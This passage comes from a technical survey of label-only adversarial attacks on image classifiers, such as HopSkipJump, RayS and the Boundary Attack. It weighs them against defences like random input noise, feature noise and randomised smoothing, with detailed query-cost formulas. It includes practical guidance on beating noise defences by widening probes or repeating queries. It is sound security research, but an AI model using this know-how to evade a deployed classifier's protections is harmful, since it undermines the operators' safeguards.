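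Real attacks do better than the single straight line by repeating the step. HopSkipJump makes a new estimate in every round, and the sideways errors of different rounds partly cancel. Suppose an attacker on a flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions starts at five times the shortest distance and follows HopSkipJump's rules for step length and number of probes. After five rounds and about 840 probes, the attacker is at roughly 2.4 times the shortest distance.

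Measured distances fall more steeply than this model predicts. Between 1,000 and 20,000 probes, the formula predicts that the distance on CIFAR-10 will shrink by a factor of about 2.2, but HopSkipJump's median distance on a ResNet shrank by a factor of 4.3 over the same range of queries. Small query budgets therefore seem to enlarge the perturbation more on a real network than on a flat boundary. Curvature is a likely reason, since the attacker has to find the perpendicular again after each move.

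The formula also helps explain why smaller search spaces and surrogate models help so much. ARS-OPT-S draws random vectors from a space of 9,408 dimensions, while a full image for Inception-v4 has 268,203. If the true direction lay entirely inside the smaller space, 1,000 probes would lead to about 4 times the shortest distance instead of 21 times. Part of the true direction usually lies outside that space, so the real gain is smaller.

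*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) derives how closely a surrogate direction must match the true direction for adding it to improve on Sign-OPT's estimate. When the attacker has far fewer probes than dimensions, the squared cosine between the two directions must exceed about 2/(πd), which is the same m as above, the average contribution of one random probe. On CIFAR-10 the cosine needs to exceed only 0.0144, and a surrogate direction with a cosine of 0.2 contributes about as much as 200 random probes.

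### Comparisons with an almost unlimited budget

With enough queries, label-only attacks should find perturbations nearly as small as those from gradient-based attacks, and in the first such comparison they did. In 2017, Brendel and colleagues compared the label-only Boundary Attack with three gradient-based attacks: the fast gradient sign method, DeepFool, and Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W), which refines one perturbation over thousands of gradient steps. They used 1,000 images each for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 250 for ImageNet. The table shows the Boundary Attack's median l2 perturbation length divided by that of each gradient-based attack, so a value above 1 means that the Boundary Attack needed a longer perturbation. The published scores measure squared length, so the table gives the square roots of their ratios.

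| Network | Compared with fast gradient sign | Compared with DeepFool | Compared with C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 0.29 | 0.91 | 1.28 |
| CIFAR-10 network | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| VGG-19 (ImageNet) | 0.54 | 1.24 | 0.71 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.32 | 1.15 | 0.67 |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 0.26 | 1.12 | 0.92 |

The Boundary Attack's perturbations ranged from 2% shorter to 28% longer than those of the best gradient-based attack on each network. In targeted attacks, they were 5% to 32% longer than C&W's. The starting point mattered little. Ten runs on one image ended in essentially two places, about equally far from the original.

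On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack used 1.2 million forward passes through the network per image, while DeepFool needed about 7 forward and 37 backward passes and C&W needed 16,000 of each. Chen and colleagues reported that Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests per minute in 2019. At that rate, the Boundary Attack would take about 11 hours for a single image.

### Comparisons with a limited budget

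In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020) tested networks modelled on primate vision. Their "retinal" network samples the image most densely around a point of fixation, and their "cortical" network looks at crops of several sizes. They compared 1,000 steps of the Boundary Attack with 5 steps of PGD, both aiming to get a photograph of a panda classified as a shark.

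On the cortical network, the Boundary Attack's distance was 2.5 × 10⁻³, about 300 times PGD's 8.2 × 10⁻⁶. On the retinal network, it was 140 times PGD's. The paper doesn't state the unit, but the figures are probably mean squared differences, like Brendel's, because an l-infinity distance of 8.2 × 10⁻⁶ would be far below one step of an 8-bit image. If so, the Boundary Attack's perturbations were about 17 times as long as PGD's on the cortical network and about 12 times as long on the retinal network.

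That is still a large gap, but the experiment shows little about label-only attacks in general. It used one image, because the Boundary Attack was slow to run, and it stopped the attack very early. In the HopSkipJump experiments, Chen and colleagues found that the Boundary Attack's median distance for targeted attacks on ImageNet fell from 87.5 after 1,000 queries to 40.9 after 20,000, so it was still far from converging. Reddy and colleagues made the comparison to check that their networks' gradients were usable, and PGD's success supports that.

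HopSkipJump's results allow a fairer comparison at intermediate query budgets. The table compares its results for targeted attacks on ResNets with the white-box figures that Chen and colleagues quote for C&W and the basic iterative method (BIM), a close relative of PGD.

| Dataset and distance | White-box attack, average | HopSkipJump median, 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
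| CIFAR-10, l2 | C&W, 0.33 | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | BIM, 0.014 | 0.134 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| ImageNet, l2 | C&W, 0.96 | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | BIM, 0.01 | 0.329 | 0.219 | 0.091 |

On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump's perturbations start at eight to ten times the white-box distance and end below it. On ImageNet, they are still nine to eleven times the white-box distance after 20,000 queries. The white-box figures are averages, apparently taken from earlier work on other networks, so the point at which HopSkipJump falls below them on CIFAR-10 is only approximate. Chen and colleagues also report that HopSkipJump matches the white-box attacks on ImageNet within 10,000 to 15,000 queries, but that comparison is between an untargeted label-only attack and targeted white-box attacks, which have a harder task.

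The choice of label-only attack matters as much as the budget. Chen and Gu tested several attacks with 10,000 queries against an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with an l-infinity limit of 0.05. PGD succeeded on every image, RayS on 99.8%, Sign-OPT on 36.0% and HopSkipJump on 19.9%. Sign-OPT was designed for l2 distance, so an l-infinity limit puts it at a disadvantage. HopSkipJump's result is puzzlingly low, as it was in the 2026 DPAttack experiments.

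Newer attacks narrow the gap between the perturbation they find and the smallest one possible at small query budgets, but they don't close it. Xu and colleagues' December 2025 comparison includes no white-box attack, but it still shows the least by which each attack overshoots, because the smallest perturbation found by any attack is an upper limit on the true distance. On Inception-v4, the lowest mean distance was 3.05, which PARS-OPT reached with two surrogates after 10,000 queries. After 2,000 queries, HopSkipJump's mean of 44.53 was therefore at least 14 times the true mean distance, and PARS-OPT's 9.91 was at least 3 times. HopSkipJump's mean was still at least 3.8 times the true mean after 10,000 queries. In targeted attacks on the Swin Transformer, ARS-OPT-S had a mean of 34.77 after 2,000 queries and 3.79 after 20,000, so its mean at the smaller budget was at least nine times the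 true mean.

### Models whose gradients mislead

The calculation above assumes that a white-box attacker gets a useful gradient. Some defences remove that gradient without moving the decision boundary, an effect called gradient masking. In the two-pixel classifier, simply multiplying every score by 100 can do this. The score at the original image is 1, which the usual conversion turns into a probability of 73% for the correct class. After the multiplication, every label is the same and the boundary still lies 0.2 from the image, but the probability is so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1, and the computed gradient of the loss is zero. PGD then has no gradient to tell it which way to change the image, but a label-only attack is unaffected because it uses only the labels.

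In defensive distillation, the defender trains one deep network with its scores divided by a constant called the temperature, trains a second network to copy the first one's probabilities, and then removes the division. This multiplies the second network's scores by the temperature, which makes its probabilities saturate. In early tests, the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from nearly 100% to 0.5%. The rate returned to nearly 100% once attackers computed gradients from the raw scores.

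Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on distilled networks on which the fast gradient sign method failed completely. The median perturbation was 8% longer than on the undistilled network for MNIST and 52% longer for CIFAR-10. They call the sizes fairly similar, which fits MNIST better than CIFAR-10. Either the distilled CIFAR-10 network had a slightly more distant boundary, or its boundary was harder to follow with a random walk.

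HopSkipJump was tested on MNIST against three defences. With an l-infinity limit of 0.3, it fooled a distilled network on 86% of images within 1,000 queries and on 99% within 50,000. Against a defence that takes a majority vote over random points around the input, it needed 10,000 to 50,000 queries to match a white-box attack designed for such defences. On an adversarially trained network, it succeeded on 11.0% of images with 50,000 queries, compared with 7.4% for BIM.

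Gradients can also be misleading even when they don't vanish. Chen and Gu attacked five robust CIFAR-10 models with a perturbation limit of 0.031, 1,000 test images and up to 40,000 queries. Two models used standard adversarial training and TRADES, a well-established variant, and the other three used newer training methods reported to be more robust. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. PGD ran for 100 steps, once with the usual cross-entropy loss and once with the C&W loss, which compares the score of the true class with that of the highest-scoring other class.

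| Training method | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, C&W loss | RayS | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 50.6 | 51.5 | 54.0 | 76.8 |
| TRADES | 56.3 | 55.3 | 57.3 | 71.6 |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.1 | 57.9 | 42.5 | 66.6 |
| Feature scattering | 70.4 | 54.8 | 44.5 | 70.0 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 75.3 | 68.9 | 46.9 | 70.5 |

On the first two models, PGD is slightly stronger than RayS, as expected, since it has more information. On the other three, RayS finds adversarial examples within the limit for many images where PGD finds none, and it beats ordinary PGD by 18 to 28 percentage points. Even HopSkipJump, a weak attack in this test, beats ordinary PGD on adversarial interpolation.

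Chen and Gu attribute RayS's advantage over PGD to the loss PGD uses. Suppose a classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.5 for two images. For one image, a single rival class has 0.49, and for the other, two rivals have 0.25 each. The cross-entropy loss is the same for both, although the first image has almost crossed the decision boundary. The feature-scattering results support this explanation, since changing only the loss lowered accuracy under PGD from 70.4% to 54.8%. Accuracy was also 67.3% under a score-based attack using cross-entropy, compared with 55.3% under one using the C&W loss. But RayS was still 10 points stronger than PGD with the better loss, so the choice of loss doesn't explain the whole difference. RayS compares distances to the boundary directly instead of using a loss to approximate them.

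More queries do not always help, however. *RobustBlack* (2024) gave two black-box attacks that are not label-only, BASES and TREMBA, four times their normal query budget, with an l-infinity limit of 4/255. They succeeded on 2.56% and 5.24% of images against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, compared with 81.08% and 89.56% against an ordinary ResNet-50 at the normal budget. The model can also affect the size of perturbations in label-only attacks. When Brendel and colleagues attacked two commercial image-recognition models from Clarifai, a few perturbations were as small as on ImageNet networks, but most were roughly 100 to 300 times as long.

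Label-only attacks thus tend to produce larger perturbations when queries are scarce, images are large and the model's gradients are informative. The difference can nearly disappear when the attacker has many queries, and it can reverse when the model's gradients are misleading.

### Perturbation size and margin

An adversarial example's margin is its distance past the decision boundary, which is separate from the size of its perturbation. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) notes that most decision-based attacks look for the smallest perturbation that still causes a misclassification. These attacks therefore end at the boundary, with a margin of almost zero.

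At the decision boundary, the classifier's top two classes are tied, so the wrong class has a probability of about 50%, or less if other classes share some of it. In the 2020 panda experiment, the Boundary Attack's images had a probability of about 50% for the wrong class, while PGD's had nearly 100%. Reddy and colleagues call this comparison unfair because PGD explicitly raises that probability and the Boundary Attack does not, but it is still a useful measure of where each attack stops.

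A larger perturbation can have a smaller margin. On the two-pixel classifier, a label-only attack that stops at (0.6, 0.55) produces an image 0.25 from the original with no margin. PGD with an l-infinity limit of 0.17 ends at (0.43, 0.63), which is 0.24 from the original but 0.038 past the boundary. Moving the label-only image even slightly back towards the original restores the correct label, whereas the PGD image must move 16% of the way back. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 would restore the correct label about half the time for the label-only image and about 3% of the time for the PGD image.

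Saving an adversarial image to a file would sometimes be enough to undo the attack. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump's last binary search leaves the image past the decision boundary by no more than about six millionths of the interval it searches. Rounding the pixel values to 8 bits shifts an image by about 0.001 relative to a flat boundary, far more than that margin. About half of the finished examples would then return to the correct label, unless the attacker rounded the images during the search or moved them slightly further past the boundary afterwards.

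These small margins result from the attacker's goal, which has the same effect in white-box attacks. DeepFool uses gradients and still stops as soon as the label changes. A label-only attacker who has a fixed perturbation limit and finds the boundary well within that limit can continue in the same direction up to the limit without further queries.

Without such a limit, the attacker needs a larger perturbation to gain the margin, and a poorly aimed perturbation has to grow more. When a perturbation just reaches a flat boundary, lengthening it by 10% carries the image past the boundary by 10% of the shortest distance, whatever the direction. For the label-only image at (0.6, 0.55), the perturbation has to grow from 0.25 to 0.275 to gain a margin of 0.02. An attacker whose perturbation is seven times the shortest distance has to add seven times as much length for the same margin as one who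 found the shortest path.

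## The case for small random noise on every query

A label-only attacker locates the decision boundary by comparing the labels of nearly identical inputs. This requires each label to be for the exact input the attacker sent, so a defender can interfere by adding a little random noise to every query before classifying it. Byun, Go and Kim call this Small Noise Defense in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021). Qin, Fan and colleagues study the same method and try stronger noise in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021). In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Nguyen, Lao and colleagues add the noise to the network's hidden layers instead of the image.

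An operator usually cannot tell a malicious query from an ordinary one and doesn't know which attack to expect. Qin and colleagues therefore want a defence that covers every query and barely changes the answers to ordinary ones. Adding small random noise to each input takes one line of code and works on a network that is already trained, whereas adversarial training takes a lot of computation and lowers clean accuracy. Supporters of input noise accept that it won't stop an attacker who has the model, but they argue that attackers of deployed systems usually don't have it.

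In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest for robust classifiers, with a warm-up round that included the Boundary Attack. They pointed out that noise with a sigma of 0.05 stops this attack, because the boundary shifts slightly between queries and the attack can no longer follow it. They called such a defence "uninteresting" because it stops one fixed attack without removing the adversarial examples.

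### How noise misleads the attacker

Noise first disrupts the attacker's binary search. On the two-pixel classifier with the score 3a + 4b − 4, noise with a sigma of 0.02 typically shifts the score by 0.1. Suppose the attacker searches the line between the original (0.6, 0.8) and the wrongly labelled (0.6, 0), which crosses the boundary at (0.6, 0.55). The first test, at b = 0.4, has a score of −0.6, so the noise practically never changes the label. The next two tests, at 0.6 and 0.5, each give the wrong label about 2% of the time. The fourth lands exactly on the boundary, where either label is equally likely. From then on, the search narrows the interval using labels that are partly or wholly random, and it cannot return to a half it has discarded.

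HopSkipJump makes 18 such tests per search on CIFAR-10. If the search covers a distance of 1 and crosses the boundary at a right angle, only about the first six tests are much use with noise of this strength. The search may also end on the correctly classified side of the boundary, so the attacker continues from an image that isn't adversarial.

Noise disrupts the probes even more. At an l2 distance of 1, HopSkipJump uses a radius of about 0.0003, and a typical probe moves the input only 0.000006 perpendicular to the boundary. Noise with a sigma of 0.02 moves it about 0.02 along the same line, more than 3,000 times as far, so the label depends almost entirely on the noise.

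Ray-search attacks have the same weakness when they check a new direction with a single query. Nguyen and colleagues approximate the score at the tested point as the sum of two terms. The first is the difference between the tested distance and the true distance to the boundary, multiplied by the slope of the score. The second is the noise, multiplied by the score's sensitivity to it. If a new direction brings the boundary only slightly closer, the first term is small, and the noise determines whether the attacker keeps that direction.

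Small noise changes the labels of ordinary images much less often than those of attack queries, because few ordinary images lie near the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, Byun and colleagues found that noise with a sigma of 0.01 changed the labels of 2.1% of clean images and 19% to 39% of the queries sent by four label-only attacks. With a sigma of 0.001, it changed the labels of 0.2% of clean images and 13% to 31% of the queries.

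### What the noise costs on a flat boundary

The earlier formula for the accuracy of a direction estimate extends easily to noisy labels. Suppose again that the attacker probes from a point on a flat boundary in d dimensions, with probe radius δ, and the defender adds fresh noise of strength σ to every query.

1. A probe typically moves the input across the boundary by δ/√d.
2. The noise typically moves it across the boundary by σ.
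3. The label gives the sign of the two movements together. The probe accounts for a share of 1/(1 + dσ²/δ²) of their combined variance.
4. The useful component of each probe shrinks by the square root of that share. In the formula for the cosine, √(m/(m + 1/B)), this divides m by 1 + dσ²/δ².

To get the same accuracy as before, the attacker must therefore multiply his number of probes B by

1 + dσ²/δ²

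The table gives this factor for a CIFAR-10 image, where d is 3,072.

| Probe radius | Sigma 0.001 | Sigma 0.01 | Sigma 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 32 | 3,100 | 12,300 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 32 | 124 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

Without noise, 1,000 probes give a cosine of 0.41 between the estimate and the true direction. With noise of sigma 0.02 and a probe radius of 0.1, 1,000 probes give a cosine of 0.04, and the attacker would need 124,000 to reach 0.41.

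Noise added to d values has a total l2 length of about σ√d, so the factor in the formula is 1 plus the square of the ratio of the noise's length to the probe's length. On CIFAR-10, a sigma of 0.01 gives noise about 0.55 long, which is more than the usual l2 limit of 0.5 for an attack. Yet the noise moves the image only about 0.01 in any one direction, including the direction that matters for the label, so it can swamp a probe without changing the labels of most clean images. At the same sigma, noise has more effect on larger images. For probes of radius 1, a sigma of 0.01 multiplies the number of queries needed by 16 on an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, compared with 1.3 on CIFAR-10.

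Qin and colleagues derive a similar dependence for score-based attacks. Their upper bound on the number of queries grows with (α + 0.71)², where α is the size of the defender's noise divided by the size of the attacker's, both measured per pixel value. Since α² equals dσ²/δ², in both results the number of queries an attacker needs grows with the square of this ratio when the noise is heavy.

### Wider probes and their price

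An attacker who knows about the noise can widen his probes. In the table, increasing the probe radius from 0.1 to 1 cuts the factor for a sigma of 0.02 from 124 to 2.2. He could widen them indefinitely if the boundary were flat, but real boundaries curve, which limits how wide a useful probe can be.

If the boundary is part of a sphere of radius R, a move of length δ in any sideways direction leaves the input about δ²/(2R) off the boundary. The informative part of the probe is its movement across the boundary, which is only about δ/√d. The two distances are equal when δ is 2R/√d, or about R/28 for a CIFAR-10 image. With wider probes, more and more labels are the same and give the attacker no information. To use probes of radius 1, the attacker needs a boundary with a radius of curvature of about 28 or more. Shifting the centre of the probes can even out the labels, but finding the right shift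 takes further queries.

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) measured both sides of this trade-off with score-based attacks in *Supplementary Materials of Random Noise Defense against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. One attack, NES, estimates a gradient from the scores of random probes. Against noise with a sigma of 0.02, it failed on 68.8% of CIFAR-10 images with probes of 0.0001 per pixel value, 48.4% with probes of 0.001 and 6% with probes of 0.01. On ImageNet, even without a defence, increasing the probe size from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%, and that of Bandit, another gradient-estimating attack, from 5.0% to 25.7%.

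Small noise alone is therefore a weaker defence than tests with standard attack settings suggest. Byun and colleagues had discussed wider probes but ran their adaptive tests only with repeated queries, and Qin and colleagues say that this earlier work overestimated the protection from small noise. Their remedy is to add more noise. They first fine-tune the network on images with added Gaussian noise, so that it tolerates a sigma of 0.05 in use. The table shows their results for a large CIFAR-10 network against three score-based attacks, including Square, which changes square patches at random. The attack columns give the percentage of images on which each attack failed, after the experimenters had tuned its probe size and number of repeats per query.

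| Defence | Clean accuracy | NES | Bandit | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Noise, sigma 0.02 | 93.6 | 5.0 | 47.8 | 11.6 |
| Fine-tuning alone | 91.7 | 40.7 | 11.6 | 6.1 |
| Fine-tuning and noise, sigma 0.05 | 92.4 | 51.6 | 84.1 | 37.8 |
| Adversarial training alone | 89.5 | 80.7 | 62.3 | 49.9 |
| Adversarial training and noise, sigma 0.05 | 87.4 | 84.2 | 89.1 | 73.0 |

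Against a tuned NES, noise of 0.02 lowers clean accuracy by three points and adds almost no robustness. Most of the robustness gain against NES comes from fine-tuning alone, while most of the gain against Bandit comes from the noise. On ImageNet, a sigma of 0.02 lowered clean accuracy from 74.9% to 73.0%, and fine-tuning with a sigma of 0.05 lowered it to 71.2%.

These attackers could see the model's scores. A label-only attacker faces the same trade-off between noise and curvature but gets less information from each query, so the percentages don't apply to that attacker.

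### Why a gradient attacker can average the noise away

Noise this small hardly hinders an attacker who can compute gradients. If the boundary is flat, the gradient is the same everywhere, so moving the image by a small random amount doesn't change the gradient. If the boundary is curved, each noisy gradient contains some error, but the attacker can remove much of it by averaging gradients over many noise samples, a method called expectation over transformation.

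If the error in one noisy gradient is as long as the gradient itself and points in a random direction each time, a single gradient has a cosine of 0.71 with the average gradient, and the mean of ten has a cosine of 0.95. A label-only attacker needs about 48,000 probes to reach a cosine of 0.95 on a CIFAR-10 image with no noise, and about 6 million if the defence adds noise with a sigma of 0.02 and his probe radius is 0.1. The gradient attacker learns so much from each backward pass that he can lose most of it to noise and still aim well.

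### Noise strong enough for a guarantee

Stronger noise can protect a classifier even from an attacker with gradients. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation below a certain l2 length can change this label. In the two-class form of the result,

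radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where p is the probability of the top class under the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If p is 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so a guarantee out to a distance of 0.5 requires a sigma of about 0.39. On the two-pixel classifier, noise with a sigma of 0.2 leaves the label unchanged 84% of the time. The inverse normal of 0.84 is 1, and the formula gives a radius of 0.2, which is exactly the distance to the boundary.

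A sigma of 0.02 guarantees very little. Even if the top class has a probability of 0.999, the certified radius is only 0.06. Byun and colleagues note that certified defences use a sigma of at least 0.25, whereas their own defence uses 0.01.

The two purposes need such different strengths because they depend on different measures of the noise. The noise's total length, σ√d, must be comparable to the length of the attacker's probes to spoil his feedback, whereas σ itself must be comparable to the length of the whole perturbation to guarantee a label. The square root of d is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for an ImageNet image of 150,528 values.

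Small-noise defences return the label of a single noisy copy, so repeated queries can give different answers. Smoothing takes a majority vote over many noisy copies, which gives a steadier label. Qin and colleagues object that this helps a query-based attacker estimate the gradient more accurately and multiplies the computation needed for every query.

### Small input noise against label-only attacks

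Byun and colleagues tested four label-only attacks on a small ResNet, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that the undefended network classified correctly and an l2 limit of 1.0. The table gives the percentage of images on which each attack succeeded within 10,000 queries.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Boundary Attack | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump | GeoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3 | 84.6 | 91.2 | 89.2 | 76.5 |
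| Noise, sigma 0.001 | 91.3 | 61.3 | 23.4 | 81.9 | 12.2 |
| Noise, sigma 0.01 | 90.6 | 20.0 | 22.8 | 22.7 | 12.4 |
| Noise, sigma 0.02 | 87.6 | not given | 26.6 | 30.1 | not given |

Adding random noise with a sigma of 0.01 to each query cuts every attack's success rate to below 25% and lowers clean accuracy by less than one point. Two older defences that add much heavier noise inside the network held the attacks to similar rates, but their clean accuracy was only 83.4% and 85.2%.

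The noise strength needed varies even among label-only attacks. Noise of 0.001 is enough against Sign-OPT and GeoDA, but HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack still succeed on most images. Under HopSkipJump's published rule for the probe radius, this noise would multiply the number of probes it needs by about 29,000 at a distance of 1, so the attack should have done much worse. But Byun and colleagues ran a toolbox version with its default settings, which may use wider probes.

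Doubling sigma from 0.01 to 0.02 made the defence worse against both attacks tested, probably in part because the extra noise makes the model misclassify more images. Clean accuracy fell by three points, while Sign-OPT's success rate rose by almost four and HopSkipJump's by more than seven. The extra misclassifications can't fully explain HopSkipJump's increase.

A variant multiplies the noise on each query by a new random number between 0 and 1. With a maximum sigma of 0.02 and multipliers concentrated around one half, the noise had the same average length as with a fixed sigma of 0.01. Clean accuracy was almost identical, at 90.4%. Sign-OPT succeeded slightly less often, on 22.1% of images, and HopSkipJump slightly more often, on 25.0%, so varying the strength brought no clear benefit.

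The ImageNet test used 250 images, a ResNet-50, an l2 limit of 5.0 and up to 20,000 queries. It included a defence that randomly resizes and pads each image.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump | GeoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 88.0 | 99.6 | 72.0 |
| Noise, sigma 0.001 | 76.1 | 8.0 | 32.4 | 9.2 |
| Noise, sigma 0.01 | 75.5 | 7.2 | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| Random resizing and padding | 74.3 | 13.2 | 16.0 | 15.2 |
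| Adversarial training | 57.9 | 32.4 | 36.0 | 35.6 |

With noise at a sigma of 0.01, extra queries can worsen the attacker's results. Between 5,000 and 20,000 queries, Sign-OPT's mean l2 distance rose from 41 to 88, whereas on the undefended network it fell from 9.7 to 2.4.

The advantage of noise over adversarial training is smaller than it looks. The ordinary network classified all the images correctly, but the adversarially trained network got some of them wrong before any attack. Byun and colleagues give success rates with and without such images for another experiment in the same paper, on an attack that combines queries with surrogate models. Including them raises the success rate by 26 percentage points for the adversarially trained network and by 1.6 points for noise of 0.01. If the table above also counts such images as successes, label-only attacks actually changed the label on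 about 6% to 10% of images under adversarial training and about 6% to 7% under noise. The main advantage of noise is its clean accuracy, which is 18 points higher.

That other experiment also shows a gap in the defence. The attacker can get directions from surrogates without using the target's answers, so noise in those answers doesn't affect them. The combined attack, which uses the target's scores, still succeeded on 61.2% of images against noise of 0.01. Against an adversarially trained network with the same noise, it succeeded on 42.4%, or 16.4% without the images that the network misclassified before the attack.

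### Repeating each query

Byun and colleagues also tested a version of HopSkipJump that repeats each query and takes the majority label, using CIFAR-10 and noise of 0.01. The table shows its success rate in percent by the total number of queries, including repetitions.

| Copies of each query | 10,000 queries | 50,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.7 | 29.0 | 30.1 | 31.0 |
| 5 | 18.2 | 29.3 | not given | not given |
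| 10 | not given | 27.3 | 34.9 | not given |
| 20 | not given | not given | 34.0 | 46.6 |

Byun and colleagues stress that repeating each query lowers an attack's success rate on a fixed budget. This is true at 10,000 queries, but repetition makes little difference at 50,000 and clearly helps the attacker at 200,000. How well the defence works therefore depends on the query budget, though 200,000 queries per image is far more than most operators would allow. Sending each query ten times, with ten times the total budget, also raised the Boundary Attack's success rate from 20.0% to 32.9%, but did not help Sign-OPT or GeoDA.

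Repeating queries is an inefficient way to estimate a direction. On a flat boundary with heavy noise, taking a majority vote over many copies of each probe needs about 1.6 times as many queries as sending a new probe every time. An attack rebuilt for noisy labels can therefore use new probes to estimate directions and repeat queries in the binary search, where repetition makes more sense because the attacker needs the true label of one particular point.

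Averaging is much more effective when the attacker can read scores. Nguyen and colleagues ran the Square attack against input noise on VGG19, an older convolutional network, fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. After 10,000 queries, the network's robust accuracy was 27.1% when the attack sent each input once and 3.2% when it sent each input ten times.

### Noise inside the network

The randomised features defence applies the same idea to a network's hidden layers. It runs the image through the first layers as usual, adds Gaussian noise to the resulting features and passes them to the remaining layers. The defender has to choose a layer and a noise scale.

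Nguyen and colleagues choose the layer using two measurements. The first is how sensitive the attacker's loss is to changes in the layer's features, relative to changes in the input. For score-based attacks, they show that the chance of misleading the attacker rises with this ratio and with the size of the noise relative to the attacker's probe. The second is how much noise they can add at a layer before clean accuracy falls. For each image, they subtract the highest score among the other classes from the true class's score, then divide by the length of the loss gradient at that layer. This quotient approximates the distance to the decision boundary in feature space. The amount of noise that lowers accuracy by 1% is proportional to the 1st percentile of these quotients across images.

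For a given loss of accuracy, each layer's robustness value is the noise it can tolerate multiplied by the length of the gradient. On VGG19, this value is about the same for the first few layers as for the input, and higher for deeper layers. Nguyen and colleagues therefore add noise only near the end of the network in their experiments. They choose the scale of the noise so that it lowers clean accuracy by a fixed amount, about 1% or 2% on ImageNet and 2% or 4% on CIFAR-10.

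The advantage of adding noise at deeper layers depends on those layers tolerating more noise. At the same noise scale, a vision transformer's robust accuracy under the Square attack was 77.3% with noise at layer 1 and 48.3% with noise at layer 11.

The tests against label-only attacks used RayS and SignFlip on CIFAR-10. SignFlip repeatedly shrinks the perturbation and flips the signs of randomly chosen entries. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

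| Network and defence | Clean accuracy | RayS | SignFlip |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 97.7 | 0.1 | 20.5 |
| ResNet-50, input noise | 93.5 | 12.0 | 85.5 |
| ResNet-50, feature noise | 92.1 | 14.4 | 82.5 |
| VGG19, none | 96.3 | 0.0 | 6.4 |
| VGG19, input noise | 93.4 | 8.1 | 86.0 |
| VGG19, feature noise | 93.5 | 15.4 | 76.5 |

Feature noise does slightly better than input noise against RayS but worse against SignFlip, so these results give no general reason to prefer it against label-only attackers. Its advantage is clearer against score-based attacks. On VGG19, at about the same clean accuracy, robust accuracy after 10,000 Square queries was 62.8% with feature noise and 39.8% with input noise. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a defence that alters the scores but keeps the label. As expected, it made practically no difference to either label-only attack.

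Both kinds of noise stop SignFlip on most images, but RayS defeats them on at least 84%. Nguyen and colleagues remark that RayS does more damage than the score-based attacks even though it uses only labels. A likely reason is the size of its steps. At an l-infinity distance of 8/255, flipping the signs of half the entries changes each of them by 16/255, a move more than twice as long as noise with a sigma of 0.02, whatever the size of the image. RayS also flips neighbouring pixels together, which tends to affect the label more than scattered changes do. The noise is ten times as long as the move only when RayS reaches blocks of about a thousandth of the image, and by then the attack may already have succeeded. To match the length of a half-image flip, the noise would need a sigma of about 0.044, and less than half of that already lowered the clean accuracy of Byun and colleagues' CIFAR-10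 network by almost four points.

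## The case for defending only inputs near the decision boundary

Noise strong enough to hold off a label-only attacker can also change the labels of many ordinary images. Supporters of conditional defences argue that most of this damage is unnecessary. A label-only attacker has to query near the decision boundary, where the top two classes are almost tied and the classifier's confidence (the probability of its top class) is low. Most ordinary images get high confidence, so a defender can apply a strong defence to low-confidence inputs and leave the rest alone.

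*Closing the Gap* (Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues, 2023) measured how well confidence separates the two groups. On CIFAR-10, 90% of correctly classified images had confidence above 0.9. The separation is weaker with more classes. On ImageNet and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, only 80% of correctly classified images had confidence above 0.5.

On the two-pixel classifier, confidence is 50% at the boundary, 73% at the original image and 80% at a distance of 0.277 from the boundary. A defence with a tau of 0.8 therefore covers inputs within 0.277 of the boundary on either side. The original image is one of these inputs, so an honest user who sends it also gets the defended answer.

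### Noise on the output

A defender can add noise to the classifier's output probabilities instead of to the image. The classifier then returns the class with the highest noisy probability. The noise alters every answer a score-based attacker receives, but it affects a label-only attacker's answer only when it changes the top class.

That chance depends on how far the top class leads the runner-up. If each probability gets independent noise with standard deviation σ, the difference between two of them gets noise with standard deviation σ√2. The runner-up overtakes a lead of δ with probability

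1 − Φ(δ / (σ√2))

where Φ is the normal distribution function. Park, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Output Randomization*, derive this result but print it without the square root. With a sigma of 0.1, the runner-up wins half the time when the two classes are tied, 24% of the time when the lead is 0.1, and 0.02% of the time when the lead is 0.5. Output noise is thus already concentrated near the boundary, even when the defender adds it to every answer. This sigma is in units of probability, so its values are not comparable with those for noise on pixels.

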